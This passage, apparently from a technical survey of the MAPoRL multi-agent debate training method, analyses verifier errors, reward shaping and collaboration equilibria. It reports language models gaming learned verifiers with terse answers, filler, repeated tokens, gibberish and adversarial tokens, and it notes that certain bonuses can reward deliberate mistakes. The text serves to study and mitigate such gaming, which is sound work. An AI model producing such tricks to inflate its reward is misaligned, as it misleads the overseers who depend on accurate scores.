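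Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean checker. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A verifier's accuracy of 91% is therefore weak evidence of how reliable it will be in training. If the other 9% includes a kind of wrong answer that nearly always passes, the agents can learn to produce it.

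### How MAPoRL's agents gamed it

Park and colleagues found four kinds of gaming and added a countermeasure for each.

| What the agents wrote | Countermeasure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very short answers with hardly any reasoning | A penalty below 50 tokens | Partly effective: agents sometimes got round it with alternative end markers, and on ANLI they wrote filler |
| Meaningless text, on ANLI only | A prompt that checks for proper reasoning, whether or not the answer is right | Effective |
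| Short sequences of tokens, repeated | A score of −10 if a sequence repeats more than three times in a row, except for numbers | No separate result; a few repetitions remain free |
| Extra words or punctuation after the boxed answer | A penalty for any token after the box | No separate result |

They write that these measures made gaming much rarer, but they give no counts, and they call gaming a persistent challenge. Each rule blocks one way of gaming the verifier, so somebody has to notice any new one before it can be blocked.

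Anyone who reads the answers can spot all four tricks. A plausible mistake in the middle of a fluent solution is harder to spot, and none of the penalties applies to it.

Other researchers have found similar tricks and responded similarly. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a model that gave away its answer early or put its reasoning outside the required tags, and adds penalties for both. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training filled its outputs with increasingly complex code until the language model judging them accepted wrong results. A general check on style stopped this, much as the reasoning prompt did on ANLI.

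### Why several agents arrive at the same trick

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard question scores 0.3 on average, and a certain kind of empty answer scores 0.9. Whenever agent A or agent B happens to write the empty answer, its advantage is about +0.6, and training makes that agent more likely to write such an answer again. Both agents begin as copies of one model, so they are about equally likely to first write such an answer by chance. B also reads A's answer and its score, which may lead B to write something similar.

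The agents can do this without agreeing to, and it isn't collusion, because A would get the same reward for the empty answer if its partner were honest. But it removes one of the main benefits of having several agents, since a majority vote can't correct a mistake that all three make.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show which mistakes are likely to spread within a single model. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions, few enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each question, their checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer was different for each question in some runs and the same for all 64 in others.

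Before training, about 13% of the answers that earned a reward were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when each question had a different accepted mistake. When all questions shared the same accepted mistake, the figure after training averaged 16%, with individual runs between 2% and 56%. With the learning rate tripled, the shared mistake spread in all ten runs, and the share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose by an average of 60 percentage points.

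This happens because the model uses the same weights for every question. When the checker accepts a mistake on one question, that mistake becomes more likely on other questions too, and when the checker rejects it, it becomes less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each question separate weights, the number of questions that shared a mistake no longer mattered. As a rough rule, a mistake spreads if the checker accepts it at a higher rate across questions than it accepts the model's answers overall. If the checker accepts 60% of all answers, a mistake that passes on 90% of questions spreads, and one that passes on 20% dies out. Li and colleagues derive this rule under simplifying assumptions that their model does not fully meet.

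Meaningless filler doesn't depend on the question, so its use can spread from one question to others. Each MAPoRL agent has its own adapters, so this would happen separately in each agent, but with the same result because the same verifier scores them all.

Trained verifiers can have such general weaknesses. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched for 100 tokens that would raise a verifier's scores for flawed solutions to eight competition problems. Adding the same tokens to flawed solutions to eight other problems raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.92. Most of the tokens were formatting or connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Against a larger version of the verifier, the attack raised the average only from 0.32 to 0.38. It also required access to the verifier's internal calculations, whereas agents in training can only try answers and see the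 scores.

### The agents change and the verifier does not

Park and colleagues trained MAPoRL's verifier on solutions that the base model wrote before any training. They found it crucial that the solutions and the verifier come from the same base model. When they trained a verifier built on one model with solutions from another, its loss did not fall. The verifier seems to depend on familiarity with how one particular model writes.

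Reinforcement learning then changes how the agents write. The agents also revise their answers after reading their partners', but Park and colleagues describe the verifier's training data as direct solutions. If the base model almost never made a certain kind of mistake, the verifier had no chance to learn to recognise it. Training will still reinforce that mistake if an agent makes it and the verifier scores it highly.

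The mistakes also become harder to detect as models improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that language models acting as verifiers catch a smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share for one verifier fell from 68% to 17%. The study compared different finished models rather than stages in one model's training, so Gupta and Joshi treat the same decline during training as a hypothesis for most checkers. But they cite one training study in which a fixed verifier became less accurate as the model learned.

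Suppose MAPoRL's agents improve from 61% to 80% correct, while the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts rises from 9% to 30%. About 92% of accepted answers are still correct, so the verifier looks nearly as reliable as before. But a wrong answer now earns an average reward of 0.30 and a correct one 0.91, so correcting a mistake adds only 0.61 to the reward, down from 0.82.

### How far gaming can go

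Tiwari and colleagues also used trained verifiers as the only reward in reinforcement learning. One of these verifiers, like MAPoRL's, estimates the probability of success. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The verifier's average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the model's accuracy never exceeded 4%.

To find out how much of the gain came from style, they reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's solutions had scored 0.246, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% did not come from correct answers either, since accuracy stayed close to zero.

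Their second verifier looks for the first wrong step in a solution. The model trained with it ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no wrong step, so it received a perfect score. MAPoRL's very short answers may have worked for a similar reason, since they contained little that the verifier could mark down.

The AIME problems were far too hard for this model, so training had almost no right answers to reinforce. On easier questions, the harm from training on a verifier's scores depends on the model. *VeriGate* (2026) compares training with a rule-based check to training with only the scores of a verifier that judges each step. On GSM8K, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 71.1% with the check and 31.2% with the verifier, while a model with 7 billion reached 92.3% and 92.0%. MAPoRL's main agents, with 3.4 billion parameters, are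 between those two models in size.

A more accurate verifier can also be easier to game. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) further trained a small language model that compares answers with the correct one. It then caught 62% of the right answers that a rule-based check had missed, up from 49%. But when it was used in reinforcement learning, the rewards it gave jumped after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply. To earn these rewards, the model in training had learned to write a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. The original verifier was not gamed in the same experiment, but it was still easy to fool in separate tests, so the model in training may not have found its weaknesses.

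Both versions write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and text in the answer can cause errors in this reasoning. A third verifier, which gives its verdict directly, stayed reliable in training, with rewards within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. MAPoRL's verifier also outputs a number directly, which should help, but unlike the third verifier, it is not given the correct answer.

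Scoring answers directly does not guarantee that a model will detect gaming. *HARVE* (2026) reports a test of eight reward models, which score each answer with a single number, on pairs of one good answer and one written to game the score. The models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of gaming.

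Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, isolated the kind of error that causes gaming. They trained a model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked an action. A program can work out exactly which facts decided each case, so they could train with a flawed verifier while recording the true score. One flawed verifier checked whether the facts in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to list nearly every fact, in one case eight where only three mattered. The verifier's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the true score instead raised it to 0.87.

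A verifier with random errors only weakened the training. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring in advance how often a verifier gives the worse of two answers a higher score, and whether its scores tend to be too high. MAPoRL's single accuracy figure doesn't measure either.

### What could replace or support the verifier

The reward can rise while accuracy falls, so a rising reward doesn't show whether agents are gaming the verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers and a tenth of those are wrong, so that 54% of all answers are right. Later it accepts 80%, but four-tenths of those are wrong, so only 48% are right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method that relies only on the verifier's judgments can reliably detect this, because the training records are identical whenever the verifier accepts the same answers, regardless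 of which ones are wrong. More data from the same verifier doesn't help, so detection requires another source of information.

**Rule-based checks.** The most direct source of reward is the known correct answer. Park and colleagues note that DeepSeek used known answers instead of trained verifiers for its R1 model, to prevent gaming. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that when three widely used rule-based checks in mathematics accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But the checks rejected some right answers in unfamiliar forms, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". They recognised 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. *TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of the answers one check rejected were right.

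These rejections withhold reward from good answers, but they don't usually teach a model to write bad ones. They would also have been rare in MAPoRL, because GSM8K's answers are whole numbers and ANLI's are one of three labels. Park and colleagues had answers to their training questions, so they could have used a rule-based check. An agent that wrote nonsense and guessed on ANLI would still have earned the reward about a third of the time, but no agent could have used wording to raise its reward above its actual accuracy.

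However, a rule-based check gives no signal when every answer is wrong. *VeriGate* therefore uses the trained verifier only in that case, to compare the steps of the failed attempts. The small model then reached 72.1% on GSM8K, slightly more than with the check alone. In a debate, this would help on questions that all agents get wrong in every turn. A trained verifier's approval is also least reliable on those questions, so it matters that *VeriGate* uses the scores only to rank steps within a group of failures.

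Huang, Zeng and colleagues combine the two in the opposite order, running their check first and then having a language model review the answers the check rejected. This raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by about a quarter. But the review step can also be gamed, and their specially trained verifier failed when used there.

**Refreshed verifiers.** Another option is to keep training the verifier on the agents' current writing. Park and colleagues could have had the partly trained agents answer the verifier's 7,463 questions again, debates included, and added the newly marked answers to its training data. This would address the drift, but it only works for tricks the agents have already found. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that other researchers retrained on known tricks. The number of wrong answers it accepted during training fell from 655 to 42 on average.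 A new search then found more tricks, which fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Moya and colleagues use less outside information. They check whether some of the accepted answers are right and use the results to correct the direction of training. In their language model experiment, this reversed a decline in accuracy. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's bias towards mistakes. Occasional checks may not be enough, since Egashira and colleagues needed a perfect checker at every second training step to prevent collapse in their experiments.

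A second verifier can expose gaming of the first. In *VeriGate*, the model trained only on one verifier's scores averaged 0.51 from that verifier and 0.03 from another. The model trained with the combined method averaged 0.20 and 0.14. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends this kind of test, with a panel of verifiers not used in training. The test is no longer independent if the panel's scores become the reward.

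The panel also needs members that make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent ones. Several copies of MAPoRL's verifier, trained on solutions from the same base model, would probably agree even more. When there is time to repair only some errors, Li and colleagues advise starting with those the model repeats across questions. In their experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of errors produced accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

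A less detailed score gives agents fewer small differences to exploit. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' flawed verifiers did not distinguish between certain related facts, but still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. They call this flaw harmless, though it may have lowered the true scores somewhat. Two runs ended at 0.84 and 0.81, compared with 0.84 and 0.91 with the exact verifier. A verifier that checked only whether the decision was right was too coarse. Nearly every answer passed, and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps.

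Rounding MAPoRL's scores to 0 or 1 would remove the incentive to polish an answer to raise its score from 0.84 to 0.95. It would also erase the difference between a wrong answer that scores 0.17 and one that scores 0.45, and a trick that gets an answer past 0.5 would earn the full reward.

In *Adaptive Coopetition* (Huang, Miin and colleagues, 2025), agents use changes in the verifier's score during a debate to decide whether to build on a partner's reasoning or ask for criticism. The method does not train the agents, so they cannot gradually learn the verifier's weaknesses, although a misleading score can still send a debate the wrong way. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, three different models reached 54% accuracy with this method, compared with 37% to 44% for single models and ordinary debate. Huang, Miin and colleagues have not yet tested how much of the gain would remain with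 a less accurate verifier.

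## February 2025: rewarding an agent for what the others answer next

The immediate reward gives no credit for useful subtotals in a wrong answer, like those in the debate about the serum. An agent trained only on this reward would learn to avoid such answers, even if they helped its partners. MAPoRL therefore has two other rewards that take later turns into account, and a set of bonuses for correcting mistakes.

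### Three rewards for the same answer

Let $V_{ta}$ be the verifier's score for the answer that agent $a$ gives at turn $t$, in a debate with $A$ agents and $T$ turns. The immediate reward is simply $V_{ta}$. The *cumulative reward* averages it with the same agent's later scores:

$$R^{\text{cum}}_{ta} = \frac{\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, V_{t'a}}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes later turns count for less. The influence-aware reward has the same form, but from the next turn onwards it uses the average score of all the agents, $\bar V_{t'}$, instead of the agent's own:

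$$R^{\text{inf}}_{ta} = \frac{V_{ta} + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, \bar V_{t'}}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}}, \qquad \bar V_{t'} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A} V_{t'j}$$

Suppose three agents debate for two turns without discounting. One agent's first answer scores 0.2. In the second turn it scores 0.9 and its partners score 0.8 and 0.7. Its first answer then earns:

- 0.2 under the immediate reward,
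- $(0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55$ under the cumulative reward,
- $(0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5$ under the influence-aware reward, because the three second-turn scores average 0.8.

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the last two figures fall to 0.43 and 0.40, because the poor first score now has twice the weight of the second turn. The last turn of a debate has no later answers to include, so all three rewards are the same.

The influence-aware reward for a first answer in this debate gives a weight of one half to the agent's current score, one sixth to its own next score, and one third to its partners' next scores combined. Over three turns, the current score's weight falls to one third, and the partners' later answers together count for four ninths. In a long debate, most of an agent's early reward therefore comes from its partners' answers.

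The choice of reward can change which answer scores highest. A reward based only on the verifier may favor a terse solution, which contains less that could be marked wrong, even if the agent's partners can't follow it. Adding a reward for what the partners answer next may favor a fully explained solution instead.

| | Terse solution | Explained solution |
|---|---|---|
| Its score now | 0.9 | 0.7 |
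| The agent's next score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The partners' next scores | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Immediate reward | **0.90** | 0.70 |
| Cumulative reward | **0.90** | 0.80 |
| Influence-aware reward | 0.77 | **0.80** |

Only the influence-aware reward favours the explanation. The cumulative reward can also favour helping a partner, but only if the help later benefits the agent itself, for instance because the partner's better second answer improves the agent's own third answer.

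### One future term for the whole team

Under the influence-aware reward, all the agents that answer in a given turn get the same amount for what happens afterwards, so their rewards differ only in their own current scores.

In the serum debate, the first answers scored 0.17, 0.12 and 0.09, and all three agents then scored about 0.84. If these two turns are treated as the whole debate, the influence-aware rewards for the first answers are about 0.505, 0.480 and 0.465. The answers with the correct subtotals get no extra credit. The ranking is the same as under the immediate reward, and the gaps are half as large. An agent that supplied the key idea would have received the same reward as one that wrote nonsense with the same score.

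The word "influence" is therefore somewhat misleading. For later turns this is a team reward, and unlike a difference reward, it doesn't identify which agent caused the improvement.

Training can still identify which answers help because it averages over many debates. Once they have the question, the agents write their first answers independently, so the quality of a partner's first answer doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. Over many debates, agents that spell out their subtotals have good and bad partners about equally often. If later scores are still higher on average after answers with subtotals, those answers are the cause, and training will reinforce them.

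This takes a lot of data. Suppose the team's next scores average 0.60 after an answer with subtotals and 0.50 after one without, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between debates in both cases. With $m$ debates of each kind, the standard error of the difference is $0.4\sqrt{2/m}$, so $m$ must be about 130 for the difference of 0.10 to be twice its standard error. A difference reward measured on the same debate with and without the answer would remove much of that noise, since the question and the partners would be the same in both runs.

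The signal also weakens as the group grows. If an answer raises one partner's next score by 0.3, the group's average rises by 0.10 in a group of three and by 0.03 in a group of ten. With the same noise, detecting the effect takes about eleven times as many debates in the larger group.

In later turns, some debates are already going well when the agent writes. MAPoRL's value function can't account for this because its input leaves out the partners' earlier answers. On average, this omission doesn't favour one kind of answer over another, but it adds more noise to the training signal.

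A team term also affects gaming. On the hard question discussed earlier, an honest answer scores 0.3 and an empty one 0.9. Under the influence-aware reward in a two-turn debate, an empty first answer earns 0.7 if the agent's two partners stay honest and 0.9 if they copy the trick. This is closer to collusion than the parallel gaming that the immediate reward allows, because each agent gains when the others join in.

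### Bonuses for changing between right and wrong

Park and colleagues add transition bonuses, which reward a change from a wrong answer to a right one between consecutive turns and penalize the reverse. There are two types of transition bonus, each with two settings.

| Type | What has to change | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | The agent's own answer | $\alpha_0$, if the majority was wrong | $\alpha_1$, if the majority was right |
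| $\beta$ | The majority's answer | $\beta_0$, if the agent was wrong | $\beta_1$, if the agent was right |

A high $\alpha_0$ encourages an agent to find the right answer when most of the group is wrong, while a high $\alpha_1$ encourages it to accept a correction. A high $\beta_1$ rewards a correct agent whose group then switches to the right answer. $\beta_0$, whose purpose is less obvious, rewards wrong answers that are followed by a correct majority, such as those in the serum debate that had the right subtotals.

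The $\beta$ bonuses have the same credit problem as the influence-aware reward. All three agents in the serum debate were wrong in one turn and right in the next, so with $\beta_0 = 2$ each first answer would get a bonus of 2, whether or not it contained the subtotals. The verifier's scores can't exceed 1, so this bonus would far outweigh the 0.08 difference between the best and worst first answers.

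An $\alpha$ bonus is easier to assign, because an agent's revised answer is its own work. But the bonus doesn't show whether the agent learned something from its partners or just answered correctly on the second attempt.

### What the shaping theorem requires

Adding rewards to guide learning is called *reward shaping*, and it can easily change what an agent learns to do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Its designers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

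In a simplified version, each step has a reward of $-1$, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then total $2 - 1 = +1$, so the agent can keep collecting reward by repeating the pair forever instead of finishing. If a step back also carries a penalty of 3, the pair totals $2 - 4 = -2$, the same as before shaping, and the agent no longer gains by going back and forth.

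Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this solution. They assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and set the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A bonus of this form never changes which policies are best. Without discounting, the reason is that the bonuses along any path cancel except at the two ends:

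$$\big(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change its starting state $s_0$, so if the final potential is zero, every path receives the same total bonus and the best path stays the best. In a task of fixed length, the final potential may not be zero, so *Reward Shaping* (2023) includes a correction that subtracts it in the last step. A debate with a fixed number of turns needs the same correction.

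Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any bonus without this form makes a worse policy score best in some environments, and a designer can rule those out only by knowing more about the environment at hand. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a bonus that fails the test, though the bonus may still do no harm in a particular debate.

The $\alpha$ bonus still favours making a mistake first when $\alpha_0 = \alpha_1 = 2$ and the penalties are equally large. If a right answer has a potential of 2 and a wrong one a potential of 0, the bonus is the difference in potential between one answer and the next. But a debate starts with the question, before anyone has answered, and the bonuses begin only with the change from the first answer to the second, so they don't cover an agent's choice of first answer.

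| First and second answer | Bonus for changes only | With 2 added for a right first answer | Also with 2 subtracted for a right last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Right, wrong | −2 | 0 | 0 |

With bonuses for changes only, an agent that starts wrong and recovers gets 2 more than one that is right throughout. Adding 2 for a right first answer removes that advantage and leaves an extra reward for finishing right. The final column shows the complete potential-based form, in which the total does not depend on the answers. The agent still receives some of its reward earlier, which can speed up learning.

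**Unequal bonuses fail even with these corrections.** Suppose the bonus comes from a potential that depends on whether the agent and the majority are right. The $\alpha$ bonus is zero when the agent's answer stays wrong, whatever the majority does, so all states in which the agent is wrong must have the same potential. Likewise, all states in which it is right must share a potential. Every recovery then earns the same bonus, so $\alpha_0 = \alpha_1$. The same reasoning for the majority's answer gives $\beta_0 = \beta_1$. With unequal settings, an agent in a long debate could profit from a loop, as in the bicycle example, by recovering when the bonus is large and relapsing when the penalty is small.

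MAPoRL trains a separate policy for each turn, which limits the damage from $\alpha$. As long as the bonus for a revision goes to the revised answer, the policy that writes first answers never receives it, so it isn't rewarded for making mistakes that the second policy can correct. The sum in the table would matter if one policy received the rewards for the whole debate.

### Shaping with several agents

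With several learners, a policy that is best against one partner may be bad against another, so the natural counterpart of a best policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that potential-based bonuses leave all equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive them, because the bonuses cancel for each agent separately while the others' policies stay fixed. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) also treat games in which the agents have different rewards, as they do in MAPoRL.

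The bonuses can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game with two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe outcome worth 9 and a risky state. In the risky state, each agent picks one of two actions, and they receive 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Playing safe and matching on either action are all equilibria. Mismatching isn't, because the first agent could have played safe instead.

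Over 100 runs, agents without shaping learned to match in 72% of runs. They learned to match in every run when the potentials rose towards the matching outcome. When the potentials rose towards the mismatch, they learned neither to match nor to mismatch, and settled on the safe outcome. The misleading bonus reduced their reward somewhat but didn't create a new equilibrium.

The experimenters then tried a bonus that wasn't based on a potential. Agents received 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for entering the mismatch. A mismatch was now worth $10 + 30 - 10 = 30$, compared with 20 for a match and 9 for playing safe, and the agents learned to mismatch.

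This protection also means that if working alone is the only equilibrium under the original reward, no potential-based bonus can add a collaborative one. A designer who wants to train collaboration then has to change the incentives, as the influence-aware reward does by including the partners' later scores, and check separately that the new incentives don't favour something unwanted.

### When a wrong answer earns more

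The separate policies offer less protection against $\beta_0$, because that bonus goes to the earlier answer. Suppose two of three agents give the same wrong answer in the first of two turns, so the majority is wrong whatever the third agent writes. For simplicity, let the verifier give right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. If the third agent is right, the group's scores in the next turn average 0.6, and if it is wrong, they average 0.4. Without bonuses, its influence-aware rewards are

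$$\frac{1 + 0.6}{2} = 0.8 \quad \text{for a right answer}, \qquad \frac{0 + 0.4}{2} = 0.2 \quad \text{for a wrong one}$$

Now set $\beta_0 = 2$ and $\beta_1 = 0$. If the majority recovers with probability $p$ after the agent's wrong answer, that answer earns $0.2 + 2p$ on average. The right answer still earns 0.8, because $\beta_1$ is zero. The wrong answer therefore earns more whenever

$$0.2 + 2p > 0.8, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 0.3$$

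A recovery rate above 0.3 is quite plausible. If the agents all end up with the same answer, an average next score of 0.4 means the majority recovers 40% of the time. The reward is then 1.0 for the wrong answer and 0.8 for the right one, even though the wrong one leaves the group worse off.

The threshold falls in longer debates because the current answer has less weight. If the averages stayed at 0.6 and 0.4 through three turns, the gap between the two rewards without bonuses would shrink from 0.60 to 0.47, and the wrong answer would earn more if the recovery rate were above 23%. A less decisive verifier, which scores right answers 0.84 and wrong ones 0.12, also lowers the threshold to 23% in the two-turn debate.

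Several design choices limit this incentive:

- **The agent's own score stays in the reward.** A wrong answer loses most of it, so in the two-turn example any $\beta_0$ below 0.6 is too small to make up for the loss, even if the majority always recovers.
- **$\beta_1$ can match $\beta_0$.** With both set to 2 and a 60% chance of recovery after a right answer, the right answer earns $0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0$, twice as much as the wrong one.
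- **The last turn has no later majority to influence.** The policy that writes the final answers gets no $\beta$ bonus and has every reason to be right. Since the team's result comes from the final answers, mistakes in earlier turns matter only if they mislead somebody.

The drift penalty is too small to make much difference, but the incentive may weaken by itself as more agents act on it. If all three agents wrote wrong answers in the first turn, they would have less correct material to work with, and the recovery rate could fall below the threshold.

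This is an analysis of the reward formula, and Park and colleagues did not observe agents making mistakes on purpose. An agent wouldn't need to intend them, though, because training makes answers with high rewards more likely, including wrong answers that happened to come before a recovery.

### A game in which collaboration pays only if both learn it

The rewards so far determine what an agent gains by helping. Park and colleagues use their two-turn game to argue that both agents also have to learn at the same time. In the game, an agent earns $R_{\text{ind}}$ for working independently and a smaller reward, $R_{\text{col}}$, for collaborating. If both agents collaborate in the first turn, both earn a synergy reward, $R_{\text{syn}}$, in the second. The appendix gives these totals for one agent over both turns, depending on what the two agents do in the first turn.

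| | Partner collaborates | Partner works independently |
|---|---|---|
| Agent collaborates | $R_{\text{col}} + R_{\text{syn}}$ | $R_{\text{col}} + R_{\text{ind}}$ |
| Agent works independently | $2R_{\text{ind}}$ | $2R_{\text{ind}}$ |

With $R_{\text{ind}} = 0.5$, $R_{\text{col}} = 0.3$ and $R_{\text{syn}} = 1$, mutual collaboration earns each agent 1.3, while independent work earns 1.0. An agent that collaborates alone earns 0.8. Both agents collaborating and both working independently are equilibria, because neither agent gains by changing alone.

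If only one agent had to collaborate to produce the synergy, an agent with a collaborating partner would earn 1.5 by working independently and 1.3 by collaborating, so each would prefer to leave the effort to the other. Requiring both to collaborate prevents this free-riding.

Which equilibrium will two learners reach? The appendix predicts collaboration if

$$R_{\text{syn}} > 3R_{\text{ind}} - 2R_{\text{col}}$$

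The inequality holds exactly when collaboration is the better choice against a partner that decides by coin flip. Against such a partner, collaborating earns $R_{\text{col}} + \tfrac12 R_{\text{syn}} + \tfrac12 R_{\text{ind}}$ on average, which has to exceed $2R_{\text{ind}}$. Game theorists call an equilibrium that passes this test in a symmetric game *risk-dominant*.

The main text of the MAPoRL paper swaps $R_{\text{ind}}$ and $R_{\text{col}}$, giving $R_{\text{syn}} > 3R_{\text{col}} - 2R_{\text{ind}}$. The two versions can give opposite answers. With $R_{\text{ind}} = 0.6$, $R_{\text{col}} = 0.3$ and $R_{\text{syn}} = 1$, the appendix requires the synergy reward to exceed $1.8 - 0.6 = 1.2$, which it doesn't, while the main text requires it to exceed $0.9 - 1.2 = -0.3$, which it does. The appendix is right, because collaborating with a coin-flipping partner earns $0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1$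 and working independently earns 1.2. The swapped version also gets the direction wrong, since it becomes harder to satisfy as $R_{\text{col}}$ rises and easier as $R_{\text{ind}}$ rises.

### Why a coin flip decides the outcome

The prediction relies on *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016). In a *quantal response*, an agent chooses the better action more often the larger that action's advantage is, but it sometimes chooses the worse one. A number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent responds to differences in reward. At $\lambda = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the better action. *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* (Zhang, 2012) describes how to start from random choice, raise $\lambda$ gradually and follow the agents' behaviour to a single equilibrium.

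In this game the argument is short. If both agents collaborate with probability $\pi$, collaborating has the advantage

$$g(\pi) = \pi\,(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}}) - (R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}})$$

and, in the most common form of quantal response, the agents' behaviour is consistent when

$$\pi = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda g(\pi)}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, $\pi$ is one half. At any larger $\lambda$, it can equal one half only if $g(\tfrac12)$ is zero. So if $g(\tfrac12)$ is positive, $\pi$ rises above one half and stays there, collaboration keeps its advantage, and $\pi$ approaches 1. If $g(\tfrac12)$ is negative, $\pi$ falls towards 0. With $R_{\text{ind}} = 0.5$, $g(\tfrac12)$ is $+0.05$ and the agents end up collaborating. With $R_{\text{ind}} = 0.6$, $g(\tfrac12)$ is $-0.10$ and they end up working alone, although each would earn 1.3 by collaborating and earns only 1.2 alone.

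A language model doesn't start with a coin flip, however. Its habits come from earlier training, and the drift penalty pulls it back towards them. Suppose both models initially collaborate with probability $\pi_0$. With a drift penalty, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}\; e^{\lambda g(\pi)}$$

where $\lambda$ is now larger when the penalty is weaker. The same argument applies with $\pi_0$ in place of one half, so what matters is whether $g(\pi_0)$ is positive. In the game with $R_{\text{ind}} = 0.5$, that requires the models to collaborate at least 40% of the time from the start. Two models that begin at 30% will drift apart into independent work even if they train together.

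This weakens the contrast between co-training and training with a frozen partner, since both lead to independent work at 30%. If the partner is frozen at 50%, the agent learns to collaborate and earns $0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.05$. With co-training, the partner can learn to collaborate too, which raises the agent's reward to 1.3. Co-training can strengthen a moderate tendency to collaborate, but the models need that tendency first, perhaps from their prompts.

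The prediction also depends on the agents having the same payoffs. Zhang and Hofbauer show that this procedure need not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium in general two-by-two coordination games. If a strong model debates a weak one, the strong one probably gets a higher payoff by working alone, and the appendix's inequality no longer determines what they will learn.

Park and colleagues also simulate games of 10 and 20 turns. More turns can make collaboration much more attractive if its benefits last. Suppose that mutual collaboration in the first turn earned both agents $R_{\text{syn}}$ in every later turn. The share of the time a partner would have to collaborate to make it worthwhile would be

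$$\pi \ge \frac{R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}}{(T-1)(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}})}$$

With $R_{\text{ind}} = 0.6$ and $R_{\text{col}} = 0.3$, this is 75% for two turns, 37.5% for three, about 8% for ten and 4% for twenty. A real debate is unlikely to keep producing new benefits for that long, because prompted debates stopped improving after about four rounds.

The game supports counting later turns in the reward. Under the immediate reward, an agent in the first turn would choose only between $R_{\text{col}}$ and the larger $R_{\text{ind}}$, so no agent would collaborate. But the game does not support choosing the influence-aware reward over the cumulative one, because both agents always earn the same in the second turn, so averaging their later scores leaves the reward unchanged.

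The two rewards differ when help benefits only the partner. Suppose an agent in a two-turn debate can give up 0.2 of its current score to raise its one partner's next score by 0.5. Helping lowers the agent's cumulative reward. It raises the agent's influence-aware reward, because the team's average next score rises by 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 the agent gave up. If there are two partners and only one benefits, the average rises by 0.17, which is less than 0.2, so the agent does better under the influence-aware reward by not helping.

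## 2025: what the first experiments showed

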